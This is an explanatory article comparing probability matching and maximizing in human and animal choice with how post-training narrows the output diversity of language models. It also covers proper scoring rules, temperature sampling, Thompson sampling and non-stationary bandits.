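# Probability Matching, Maximizing and the Loss of Output Diversity in Fine-Tuned Language Models

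## What are probability matching and maximizing, and why compare language models to them?

Probability matching and maximizing are two ways of choosing when outcomes are uncertain. In the standard example, either a green or a red light comes on in each trial, green 70% of the time, and a player earns a small sum for each correct prediction. Maximizing means predicting green every time, while matching means predicting green on 70% of trials and red on the rest. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar contrast. A model that has only learned to predict text gives each answer about as often as it appears in text like its training data. The further training that turns the model into an assistant tends to concentrate its responses on a single answer.

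Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, work out what each strategy earns when the chance of green never changes and no trial depends on the ones before it. The maximizer is right whenever green comes on, which is 70% of the time. The matcher is right when guess and light are both green (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both red (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which makes 58%. More generally, if the likelier light has probability p, maximizing has an expected accuracy of p and matching has

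p² + (1 − p)².

The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1). It is zero when the lights are equally likely or when one of them is certain, and it is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p is 0.75. Compromises between matching and maximizing don't beat maximizing either. A player who guesses green with probability q is right with probability (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), which rises linearly to its highest value at q = 1. Each guess of red gives up a 70% chance of payment for a 30% chance, but many people still guess red some of the time even when they know the odds.

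With more than two outcomes, the matcher's accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities, and matching can lose a larger share of the accuracy that maximizing would achieve. If a question has ten possible answers, one with a 28% chance of being right and nine with 8% each, maximizing is right 28% of the time and matching about 14%.

### How the scoring rule decides which is better

Maximizing wins the light game because the game counts correct guesses. Suppose that the player instead announces a probability for green before each trial, and receives a score that depends on the announcement and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly the distribution she believes. The logarithmic score has this property. It is the logarithm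 of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. If green has true probability p and the forecaster reports q, her expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. In the 70/30 game, with natural logarithms, a report of 70% scores −0.61 on average, a report of 50% scores −0.69, and a report of 99% scores −1.39. A report of 100% has an expected score of minus infinity, because a single red light would score minus infinity.

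The zero-one score gives a point whenever the outcome that the forecaster rated most likely occurs, so reports of 51% and 99% for green get the same score. The linear score is the probability that the forecaster placed on the actual outcome. Its expected value, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), equals the accuracy of a player who guesses green with probability q, so it is also highest at q = 1. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the linear score, though intuitively appealing, is not proper, because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the outcome they think most likely. The same incentive applies to any system that samples its answers from a distribution and gets a point for each correct one.

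A person can do well under both kinds of rule by reporting a 70% chance of green and betting on green every time. This is harder for a language model, because its answers are drawn from the same probabilities that serve as its forecast.

### How language models learn and produce answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Near 0, the most likely token gets almost all the probability, and above 1, the distribution flattens. For example, if two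 tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, these become about 0.84 and 0.16 when T is 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 when T is 2.

Changing the temperature therefore moves a model between matching and maximizing, but temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers. The same answer can be phrased in ways that begin with different tokens, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." These phrasings can split the answer's probability, so choosing the most likely token at every step may not produce the most likely answer.

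A language model first gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is called a base model. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is zero only when they are identical. An ideal base model sampled at temperature 1 is therefore a probability matcher. If 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with one claim and 30% with another, the model's continuations will split 70/30 too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the same ideal and note that reaching it exactly would take a prohibitive amount of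 training data. Because such a model matches its training text rather than the world, most of its samples will repeat a mistake if most of the documents do.

A model's probabilities can be trusted as statements about the world if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by asking a model each question many times at temperature 1, grouping the replies by meaning, and treating the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this calibration results from minimizing the training loss. If a model had 70% confidence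 on questions it got right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answers, and pretraining would probably already have made such an easy improvement.

Calibration is a weaker property than matching the full distribution. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Calibration also doesn't make sampling a good way to answer questions. If a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, a single sample is right 58% of the time, while the top answer is right 70% of the time. A user who wants one correct fact is in the same position as a player in the light game, so some move towards maximizing is an improvement.

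Developers turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoner through post-training, which usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example replies with the same cross-entropy loss as before, so an ideal model would now match the examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies in which a person or another model has preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on human preferences or, in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program that checks whether the answer is right. Many RL set-ups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model,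 often the model before RL. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

Grading each reply is more like counting correct guesses than computing a logarithmic score. The same is true of many of the benchmarks developers use to compare their models. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know", so even a doubtful guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

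### Four things called matching

Comparing models to choosers requires careful wording because at least four similar ideas are easily confused. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, already found conflicting views on what the term meant. Psychologists use "probability matching" to mean choosing each option as often as it turns out to be right, as in the light game.

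The matching law relates choices to the rewards collected from each option, not to how often each outcome occurs. Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, found that pigeons divided their pecks between two keys in nearly the same proportions as the food they had obtained from each. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, warn against equating this with probability matching, because the two differ in a task with fixed odds. Suppose green comes up 70% of the time and each correct guess earns one reward. A player who always guesses green obeys the matching law, because green accounts for all her choices and all her rewards. A probability matcher violates it, because he guesses green 70% of the time but gets 84% of his rewards from it (0.49 of an average 0.58 per guess). Following the matching law is sensible mainly when a reward,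 once due, remains at an option until someone collects it. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, explain that an occasional visit to the poorer option is then worthwhile.

Thompson sampling is a method for learning by trial that chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the example of a gambler with three slot machines. She has played two of them many times and found that one pays out about 60% of the time and the other about 40%. She has barely tried the third, and expects 40% from it too, but it could be much better. Thompson sampling plays the 60% machine with probability 0.82, the well-tested 40% machine with probability close to 0, and the third with probability 0.18. If she chose in proportion to expected payouts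 instead, she would play the last two equally often.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) notes that Thompson sampling is also called probability matching, because the frequency of each choice matches the probability that the choice is optimal. In the light game with known odds, green is certain to be the better guess, so Thompson sampling would pick it on every trial. The term "probability matching" therefore covers both a policy that guesses correctly on 58% of trials in that game and one that does so on 70%.

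In game theory, another reason to vary one's choices is to keep an opponent from predicting them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies, in which Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right. Row wins if the moves match, and Column wins if they don't. In equilibrium, each player mixes moves in proportions that leave the opponent with nothing to gain from favouring either move. If a multiplier k raises Row's prize for Top against Left, Column should play Left with probability 1/k, while Row should still play Top half the time. Row's proportions depend on Column's payoffs, not Row's own, so Row has no outcome frequency to copy. With the multiplier at 8, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering, a pattern that an opponent who noticed it could exploit. A similar share of human subjects,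 96%, chose Top in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt.

### Variety within a reply and across calls

The same experiment also bears on how to measure variety. With the multiplier at 2, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, played Top in half of its replies as Row, as equilibrium prescribes. In all 1,440 of these replies, however, it chose the action listed first, so its answer never varied for a given wording of the question. The split was even only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts.

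Variety across calls is the spread of answers a model gives when it receives the same prompt many times in separate conversations. Variety within a reply is the range of alternatives in a single response. A model can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, when asked for five cat names, it may give five very different names but give the same five to everyone who asks. Within a reply, each new token depends on what the model has already written, so the model can avoid repeating itself. In separate calls, it can't see its earlier answers, so variety has to come from random draws, either of the answer itself or of the reasoning that leads to it.

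Instructions are a poor substitute for those draws. Foster also asked the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. None of the models did this reliably without a random-number tool, even when shown their own previous choices.

Which kind of variety matters depends on the use. Someone who wants an overview of opinions on a disputed question may be well served by one reply that lists them. A programmer who requests a hundred attempts at a hard problem, hoping that one will work, needs the attempts to differ. Differences between replies can also reveal that a model is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one team member's birthday, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong. Any one of those dates alone could have been mistaken for knowledge.

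None of this would matter in the light game, where a single player already knows the odds, the odds never change, no opponent is watching, and each trial has one right answer worth one point. Few of the tasks that people give to language models meet all of these conditions. The question is which departures from them make a chooser do worse by always giving its top answer.

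## Do people and animals match probabilities, and is it a mistake?

Psychologists have run versions of the light game since the early 1950s. In the first experiments, by Grant, Hake and Hornseth in 1951 and by Goodnow in 1955, people's predictions tended to match the odds. Vulkan reviewed this early work in 2000, and Koehler and James describe a second wave of research that followed. In many of the newer experiments, participants know the odds from the start. A large share still match, so matching can't simply be a failure to learn which outcome is more likely.

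A group average near 70% doesn't show that anyone is matching. If 40% of players always guess green and the other 60% guess at random, the group guesses green 70% of the time even though nobody is matching. When researchers look at players individually, they usually find some matchers, some maximizers and some overmatchers, who choose the likelier option more often than it occurs but not every time.

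Researchers disagree about why some people match probabilities. Some regard matching as a mistake that many people would correct if they thought about it. Others see it as a side effect of looking for patterns, which is often sensible.

### Matching as an intuitive mistake

Koehler and James tested people's intuitions with ten pairs of upturned cups, each with one green cup and one red. They told participants that a dollar coin lay under one cup in every pair, chosen by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. Participants marked one cup in each pair and kept any coins they found. Marking all ten green cups (maximizing) earns $7 on average, while marking seven green and three red (matching) earns $5.80. These were the two most common responses, and maximizers outnumbered matchers in this study.

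Before turning the cups over, Koehler and James described two other players, one who had picked green ten times (maximizing) and one who had picked it seven times (matching). They asked participants which strategy should earn more and which they would use in another game. Over 40% of the people who had just matched chose maximizing. In a follow-up study, participants who compared the two strategies before playing were more likely to maximize than a control group. Koehler and James conclude that many matchers never consider maximizing, because matching comes to mind first and seems good enough. This can't be the whole explanation, since many matchers didn't choose maximizing even after both strategies were described to them, although some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

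Koehler and James propose that matching comes to mind first because of expectation matching. People who hear about the die expect about seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. That expectation is correct, but they also use it to decide how many greens to guess. If this explanation is right, matching should become rarer when people think about each event separately instead of picturing the whole series.

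James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, tested this prediction. One group predicted the outcomes of ten different games, such as drawing a ball from a bingo cage or spinning a wheel of fortune, and the other played one of those games ten times. Every game had 70/30 odds, so the best strategy was the same for both groups. In the repeated game, 38% of participants matched and 44% maximized. With ten different games, only 3% matched and 70% maximized. In another experiment, participants matched more often if they first estimated how many of ten rolls would produce each outcome than if they first said which outcome was more likely on a single roll.

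Encouraging people to think harder also seems to help them maximize. Kogler and Kühberger asked participants to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes. The cards came from a deck of 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 red, so green was the best guess for every envelope. When the instructions compared the task to a lottery, 15% of participants maximized and 61% matched. When the instructions presented it as a test of statistical competence and urged people to reconsider their first answers, 43% maximized and 37% matched. Because the second set of instructions also changed the framing, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reconsidering.

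Differences between people also support this conclusion. After the cups task, participants took the cognitive reflection test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Higher scorers picked the likelier colour more often (a correlation of 0.40), even after Koehler and James controlled for mathematical ability.

Maximizing can be hard to learn from experience. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy paid participants for correct predictions and told them after every 50 trials how well an optimal strategy would have done. Only 6 of 16 people maximized for 50 trials in a row in a 300-trial experiment, but 8 of 12 did in an 1,800-trial version.

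### Matching as a search for patterns

Participants in a light game often can't know that the sequence is random. If it followed a rule, someone who worked it out would be right every time and would guess green on exactly 70% of trials. A person testing possible rules may therefore look like a matcher.

*A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) compares the possible gain and loss from searching for a pattern. If the likelier outcome has probability p, finding a pattern raises accuracy from p to 1, a gain of 1 − p over maximizing. Matching when there is no pattern lowers accuracy by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is less than that gain whenever p is below 1. With 70/30 odds, the possible gain is 30 percentage points and the possible loss is 12. If searching required matching, and if the time spent searching didn't matter,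 searching would raise expected accuracy whenever the chance of finding a pattern was above about 29%.

Feher da Silva and Baldo also simulated how such a habit could evolve. Their artificial animals had small neural networks and earned points for predicting a repeating string of 0s and 1s, two-thirds of them 1s. After 1,000 generations, animals with enough neurons for the length of their string had learned it, while the rest always predicted 1. The researchers then shuffled the digits into a random order. The animals that had learned their string now roughly matched the probabilities and were right about 56% of the time, compared with about 67% for those that always predicted 1. Selection for finding patterns can therefore produce matching as a by-product. However, each simulated animal had evolved with a single string and could not recognize randomness, which people can learn about.

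Some evidence suggests that people who match probabilities are better at finding patterns. In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) gave participants a random sequence followed by one with a repeating pattern. People who had matched during the random sequence were more likely to find the pattern than people who had maximized.

Gaissmaier and Schooler didn't think all matchers were searching, though. Some seemed to follow a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats a right guess and switches after a wrong one. With two lights, this means guessing whichever light came on last. A player who does this will guess green 70% of the time without knowing the odds or trying to match them. In one experiment, people who used this rule tended to have low working memory capacity.

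The advantage in finding patterns looks less secure after a later study with a similar design. Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell (2020), in *Maximizing as satisficing*, tested 81 individuals and 27 groups of three. In one half of the task the outcomes were random, with 67/33 odds, and in the other half a sequence of 12 outcomes repeated 24 times. Participants whose choices had been closest to matching predicted the pattern slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the pattern was associated mainly with picking the likelier option on 70% to 90% of the random trials, which is closer to overmatching than to matching. This relationship was weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

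In the same experiment, seven of the 27 groups maximized even though there was a pattern to find. They kept choosing the likelier option and were right about two-thirds of the time, when they could have been right every time. In the recorded discussions, members of some groups said that any pattern would be too complicated to work out. Schulze and colleagues call this "maximizing as satisficing", meaning that people settle for a strategy that is good enough.

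The most direct challenge to the pattern-search account came from an experiment in which some participants never saw a sequence of outcomes. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) told 120 students about a bag of green and red marbles. Half of the students watched 40 random draws one at a time, and the other half learned only the totals, 30 and 10. All of them then predicted 20 more draws for 50 cents per correct guess. Within each half, some students guessed draw by draw, and others said only how many times they would guess each colour.

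Students who saw only totals and answered with totals had no pattern to find or use, yet they came no closer to maximizing than the other students. Across all conditions, 46 of the 102 students whose data Koehler and James analysed matched exactly, and 14 maximized. In a second experiment, 46 of the 121 students analysed matched exactly, and 11 maximized. When the exact matchers later compared the two strategies, 39% of those in the first experiment and 33% of those in the second ranked maximizing as better.

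Koehler and James also object that, even when there is a sequence to study, searching for a pattern gives players no reason to give up correct guesses. Players in the light game see which light comes on no matter what they guess, so they could guess green every time while watching for a pattern, and start using the pattern only once they had found it.

Other findings are harder to fit into the expectation-matching account. When Wolford and colleagues made a sequence alternate more often, which makes it look more random to most people, participants maximized more. Participants also matched less when a second task distracted them, although distraction should make an effortless intuition more influential. A later experiment by Otto, Taylor and Markman did not find that distraction reduced matching. Koehler and James suggest that matching may be easy to think of but tiring to carry out, because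 players have to keep track of past guesses. They also suggest that people may search for patterns because they have already decided to match and need to know when to guess red. When they wrote their review, they knew of no direct test of either idea.

### How much pattern search costs in a long game

People can search for patterns and still fail to maximize mainly for other reasons. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the question of whether people search from the question of whether searching is the main cause. In their experiment, 84 young adults each made 300 predictions about whether a ball would appear on the left or right of a screen. The ball had a 70% chance of appearing on one side, and participants were told nothing about how the computer chose. Over the last 100 trials,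 they picked the more likely side 77% of the time on average.

The researchers then fitted a learning model to these choices. The model represents a player who remembers the last k outcomes and keeps a separate score for each guess after every possible run of that length. If k is 1, for example, the player learns what to guess after a left and what to guess after a right. If k is 0, the player isn't looking for patterns at all. Forgetting makes all the scores fade over time, and recency gives new outcomes more weight than old ones. The chance of picking the likelier side is

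1 / (1 + e^(−θD)),

where D is that side's lead in score over the other side and θ controls how strongly the player favours the leader. A low θ produces many seemingly random choices, which the researchers call exploration. The rule has the same form as temperature sampling in a language model, with θ in place of 1/T.

Using the model, the researchers estimated that about 85% of participants were searching for patterns, and that nearly all of these used only the last one or two outcomes. To estimate the effects of pattern search, recency and exploration, they simulated players with each habit removed, one at a time. The full model predicted that people would choose the likelier side 76% of the time late in the game. This rose to 82% without pattern search, 89% without recency and 94% without exploration.

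These results support Gaissmaier and Schooler's view that many people look for patterns, but they also suggest that pattern search explains only a small part of the shortfall. The estimates depend heavily on the model, because Feher da Silva and colleagues didn't manipulate any of the habits. "Exploration" also covers every choice the rest of the model doesn't explain, including guesses based on a pattern someone has just imagined. It can't have served the usual purpose of exploration, since participants saw the ball's position after every guess.

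Expectation matching may have played a part early on. During the first 100 trials, participants became less likely to predict the common side four trials after the ball last appeared on the rare side, as if they thought the rare side was due. This dip disappeared by the last 100 trials. Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that intuitive expectations lose their influence as rewards build habits. If so, an experiment with ten guesses and no feedback, like the cups task, may measure something slightly different from one with hundreds of rewarded trials.

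### Baboons, and people with more than two options

If maximizing required careful reasoning, other animals should be worse at it than people. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave closely matched tasks to adult humans and Guinea baboons. On each trial, the participant chose between two or three shapes on a screen. One shape was correct 70% of the time, and the other one or two made up the remaining 30%. People earned small sums of money for correct choices, and baboons earned pellets of dry wheat.

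The table shows how Saldana and colleagues classified the human participants at the end of 480 trials. Each version of the task had 39 participants.

| Strategy in the last 60 trials | Two shapes | Three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 13 | 26 |
| Overmatching | 8 | 6 |
| Matching | 11 | 2 |
| Choosing at random | 6 | 5 |
| Matching or choosing at random | 1 | 0 |

Even with two shapes, only a minority of people matched, and with three shapes almost none did. Baboons' choices resembled matching at first, but by the second block of 240 trials they mostly chose the best shape. By the end, every baboon was maximizing in both versions. Saldana and colleagues conclude that among primates, only humans match, and only in the simplest task.

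They explain the human results by pattern search. With three shapes, there are more possible patterns and more to remember, so people give up sooner and settle on the most frequent shape. Matching also lowers accuracy more with three shapes, from 70% to 53.5%, compared with 58% with two. This larger loss probably doesn't explain the results, because the difference between two and three shapes remained in another experiment where people who chose wrongly could correct their choice and still collect the money.

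The same change had a large effect on baboons. Once they could correct an error and still get the food, only 2 of 13 continued to maximize. Most of the others kept choosing the same position on the screen, whatever shape was there. Baboons therefore seem to maximize when a mistake means losing food, and to use an even easier strategy when it doesn't.

This may help explain why reports about other species conflict. Saldana and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which monkeys and rats tended to maximize while fish, pigeons and cockroaches matched, but Feher da Silva and Baldo list pigeons and fish among the maximizers. Some animal experiments allow corrections and others don't, and earlier researchers had noticed that corrections reduce maximizing. Herrnstein's pigeons don't resolve this conflict, because they followed the matching law, which relates an animal's choices to the rewards it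 has collected.

Young children also tend to maximize more than adults in these tasks. Neither the children nor the baboons probably calculated expected payoffs. Koehler and James point out that ordinary reward learning could produce the same behaviour, since guessing the more likely option is rewarded more often. Maximizing is therefore not a reliable sign of good reasoning, even though adults who reason carefully are more likely to do it.

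In some tasks, people match even when there are more than two options. Kogler and Kühberger used a deck with four colours, and most people in their lottery condition matched. Participants in that experiment and in the cups task knew the odds in advance and received no feedback between guesses, whereas Saldana and colleagues' participants had to learn the odds through hundreds of rewarded choices.

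*Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (DiBerardino and Anderson, 2025) found matching with up to seven options. In the study, 281 students played a computer game of hide-and-seek in a house with two, three, five or seven rooms. A percentage in each room showed how often the opponent would choose it. The best strategy is to always look in the most likely room when seeking and always use the least likely room when hiding.

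DiBerardino and Anderson wanted to know whether hiding would produce a mirror image of matching, which they call antimatching. With two rooms at 70% and 30%, an antimatcher hides in them 30% and 70% of the time. The opponent finds her in 42% of games, compared with 30% if she always hides in the less likely room. For n rooms, the antimatching probability for a room that the opponent picks with probability p is

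2/n − p.

If the opponent's probabilities for five rooms are 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the antimatcher's are 0%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. When a room's probability exceeds 2/n, the formula gives a negative number, so DiBerardino and Anderson substituted a nearby distribution that people could follow.

Most students' choices were close to a blend of the best strategy and either matching or antimatching. Almost any set of choices between two rooms fits such a blend, so the larger houses are a better test. In two of the three experiments, students generally came closer to the best strategy when hiding than when seeking, although in the first they did so only with five rooms. DiBerardino and Anderson suggest that people instinctively treat being found as worse than failing to find someone. They haven't tested this by varying the stakes, and the students earned course credit rather than money for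 each success.

These students could see the percentages throughout, so they didn't need to learn the odds, but their choices still fell short of the best strategy in the way the cups task would suggest. When the odds are fixed and known, the trials are independent, and each correct guess earns the same amount, matching earns less on average than maximizing whenever one outcome is more likely but not certain. The defences of matching are consistent with this. Searching for patterns can help only if the trials are not independent, and other defences rely on odds that change or on rivals who compete for the same rewards.

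## When does spreading choices pay for a single learner?

A learner explores when she gives up some expected reward now to learn something that may earn her more later. Exploration can't justify matching in the light game, because the player sees which light comes on no matter what she guesses.

With partial feedback, a learner sees only the result of the option she picked. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, for example, never learns how that patient would have done on another. Researchers call such problems multi-armed bandits, after slot machines with unknown odds. A learner who always picks the option that looks best so far can keep choosing a worse one, because she collects no evidence about the options she passes over.

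Russo and colleagues simulated a learner choosing between three options that succeeded on 90%, 80% and 70% of tries. The learner began with an estimate of 50% for each option and always chose the option with the highest estimate. If it tried the worst option first and succeeded twice, its estimate for that option rose to 75% and then drifted towards 70%. Its estimates for the two better options stayed at 50%, so it kept choosing the worst one. One remedy is to choose at random on a fixed share of tries, but this wastes tries on options that the learner already knows to be poor.

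### Matching beliefs about which option is best

Thompson sampling experiments with options that might be the best. Thompson introduced the method in 1933 for medical trials, where doctors want to help their current patients while learning which treatment works best (*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, 2025).

Suppose that treatment A has worked for 7 of 10 patients and treatment B for 1 of 2. Before the trial, the doctor thought every success rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Her belief about each treatment's success rate is now a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. For A this is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67, and for B it is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. The distribution for B is much wider because it rests on only two patients. For each new patient, the doctor takes four steps:

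1. Draw a plausible success rate for A at random from its distribution, say 0.61.
2. Draw one for B in the same way, say 0.72.
3. Give the treatment with the higher draw, in this case B.
4. Update that treatment's distribution with the result. If B fails, for example, its distribution becomes Beta(2, 3).

If A's true success rate is a, the chance that B's is higher is 1 − 3a² + 2a³. Averaging this over the distribution for A gives 25/91, or about 0.27. On the evidence so far, B therefore has a 27% chance of being the better treatment, and the doctor has the same chance of giving it to the next patient.

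The probability that B is better drops to 0.14 if B then fails and rises to 0.41 if it succeeds. Further results for A matter much less, because most of the uncertainty is about B. If ten more patients took A and it worked for seven, the probability would still be 0.25. B's share of patients shrinks towards zero only as the doctor tries B more and the evidence continues to favour A.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible outcome for each option instead of a plausible success rate. Suppose the doctor imagined one patient on each treatment, with a 67% chance of success on A and 50% on B, and chose the treatment that worked, tossing a coin if the results were the same. She would choose B 42% of the time and, if those were the true success rates, would still do so after a million patients. Thompson sampling would almost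 have stopped using B by then, because it chooses each option with the probability that the learner believes it is best, not according to how often it succeeds.

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward that a learner can expect to lose compared with always choosing the best option. Some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved that any method that learns reliably must, in the long run, try each inferior option about

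ln T / K(μ, μ*)

times in T tries. Here μ is the option's success rate, μ* is the best option's success rate, and K is the KL divergence between the two. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that the method achieves this minimum rate when every result is a success or a failure, settling a question that had been open since 1933.

With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives about 79 tries of the worse option in the first 1,000 choices and about 158 in the first million. These figures are only a guide, since the formula is a bound for the long run. A learner who always chose in proportion to the success rates would try the worse option about 417 times in the first 1,000 choices and 417,000 in the first million.

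A second guarantee holds whatever the success rates are. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proved that with N options, regret grows no faster than √(NT ln T). No method can guarantee growth slower than √(NT), so Thompson sampling's worst case is close to the best possible. Both guarantees assume that the success rates never change.

Exploration doesn't have to be random. Upper-confidence-bound methods estimate the highest plausible success rate for each option and choose the option with the highest estimate. They have similar guarantees to Thompson sampling without choosing at random. Randomness is more useful when results arrive late. If the doctor must treat 50 patients before she learns how any of them did, a fixed rule could give them all the same treatment, while Thompson sampling would divide them between A and B. Agrawal and Goyal suggest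 this may explain why Thompson sampling performed better with delayed feedback in earlier experiments.

Thompson sampling can also explore too much. If the doctor has only one more patient to treat, nothing she learns can help anyone else, so she should give A. Thompson sampling would still give B 27% of the time, which lowers the expected chance of success from 67% to 62%. Similarly, Russo and colleagues point out that a gambler who won't have time to try every machine does better to settle for the best of the few he has tried.

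In other problems, Thompson sampling explores the wrong options. Russo and colleagues describe a game with one winning option among k, plus an extra option that never gives the top prize but reveals which one does. Thompson sampling never chooses the extra option, because it has no chance of being the best. It tries the others one at a time, which takes 50.5 tries on average when k is 100. A learner that accounted for the value of information would choose the revealing option once and win every time after that.

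### When the best option changes

If success rates can change, a learner who never tries the other option can't notice that it has improved. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* describes how a learner becomes more uncertain about a drifting option the longer she leaves it untried. This makes the option more worth checking, especially if she has many choices left.

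Suppose that option A always pays a dollar on 60% of tries. Option B has good spells, when it pays a dollar every time, and bad spells, when it pays nothing. Between one trial and the next, B has a 2% chance of switching from good to bad or from bad to good. The learner knows these odds but can find out B's current state only by trying it. If B has just failed to pay, the chance that it will be good n trials later is

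(1 − 0.96ⁿ) / 2.

This is 17% after 10 trials and 28% after 20, and it never reaches 50%, so A is always the better bet for the next trial. A learner who considers only the next trial will never go back to B and will earn 60 cents per trial.

She does better if she checks B after every 12 tries of A, stays with B only while it pays, and then returns to A. She finds B in a good spell on only about one check in five, but she then gets an average of 50 paying tries in a row. Her earnings rise to 75 cents per trial, close to the 80 cents she would earn if she always knew B's state.

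A learner who mixes A and B in fixed proportions, regardless of results, doesn't get this advantage. B pays on half of all trials in the long run, so she earns less than if she always chose A. If she chose in proportion to the average payoffs, she would try B 45% of the time and earn 55 cents per trial. The learner who checks B chooses it about as often, on 48% of trials, but about nine in ten of those tries fall in good spells. Overall choice frequencies can therefore look like matching even when the learner is responding to each result.

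Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues (1988), in *Tracking a fluctuating environment*, gave pigeons a similar problem. One end of a box offered food with a steady, intermediate probability, while the probability at the other end fluctuated between high and low. The pigeons tracked the changes and got nearly as much food as they could. But the detailed timing of their checks on the fluctuating end didn't fit the optimal model, so they seem to have used a different rule that worked nearly as well.

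Chimpanzees also search more when their surroundings change. In *Chimpanzees adapt their exploration to key properties of the environment*, Haux, Engelmann and colleagues (2025) let 15 chimpanzees lift the lids of food trays for a minute before choosing between a safe option and a variable one. Over repeated trials, the chimpanzees looked under more lids when the options and the food kept changing places than when both stayed in place. They lost no food by looking, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward they would have given up for the information.

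Checking is worthwhile only if the information stays useful for long enough. In the example with options A and B, each try of B that pays earns 40 cents more than A would on average. But each visit to B ends with a try that pays nothing, which loses 60 cents compared with A. If B's chance of switching were between one third and one half, its good spells would be too short to make up for that loss, and the learner should never check.

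Thompson sampling doesn't take into account how soon information will lose its value. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a game in which a player chooses one of two coins to toss and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and before each toss there is a 99% chance that it is replaced by a new coin drawn the same way. Tossing the second coin reveals which kind it is, but this information is almost worthless by the next toss. Thompson sampling still chooses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, because that coin has about an even chance of being the better one. It earns at most 75 cents per toss on average, compared with 99 cents for always choosing the first coin.

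Liu and colleagues propose an alternative called predictive sampling. It simulates a plausible series of future rewards, uses them to estimate each option's current payoff, and picks the option with the highest estimate. In the coin game, future tosses would reveal almost nothing about the current second coin, so its estimated payoff stays near 50 cents and the method chooses the first coin. Predictive sampling outperformed Thompson sampling in all the changing environments that Liu and colleagues simulated. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) also weighs information by its future use.

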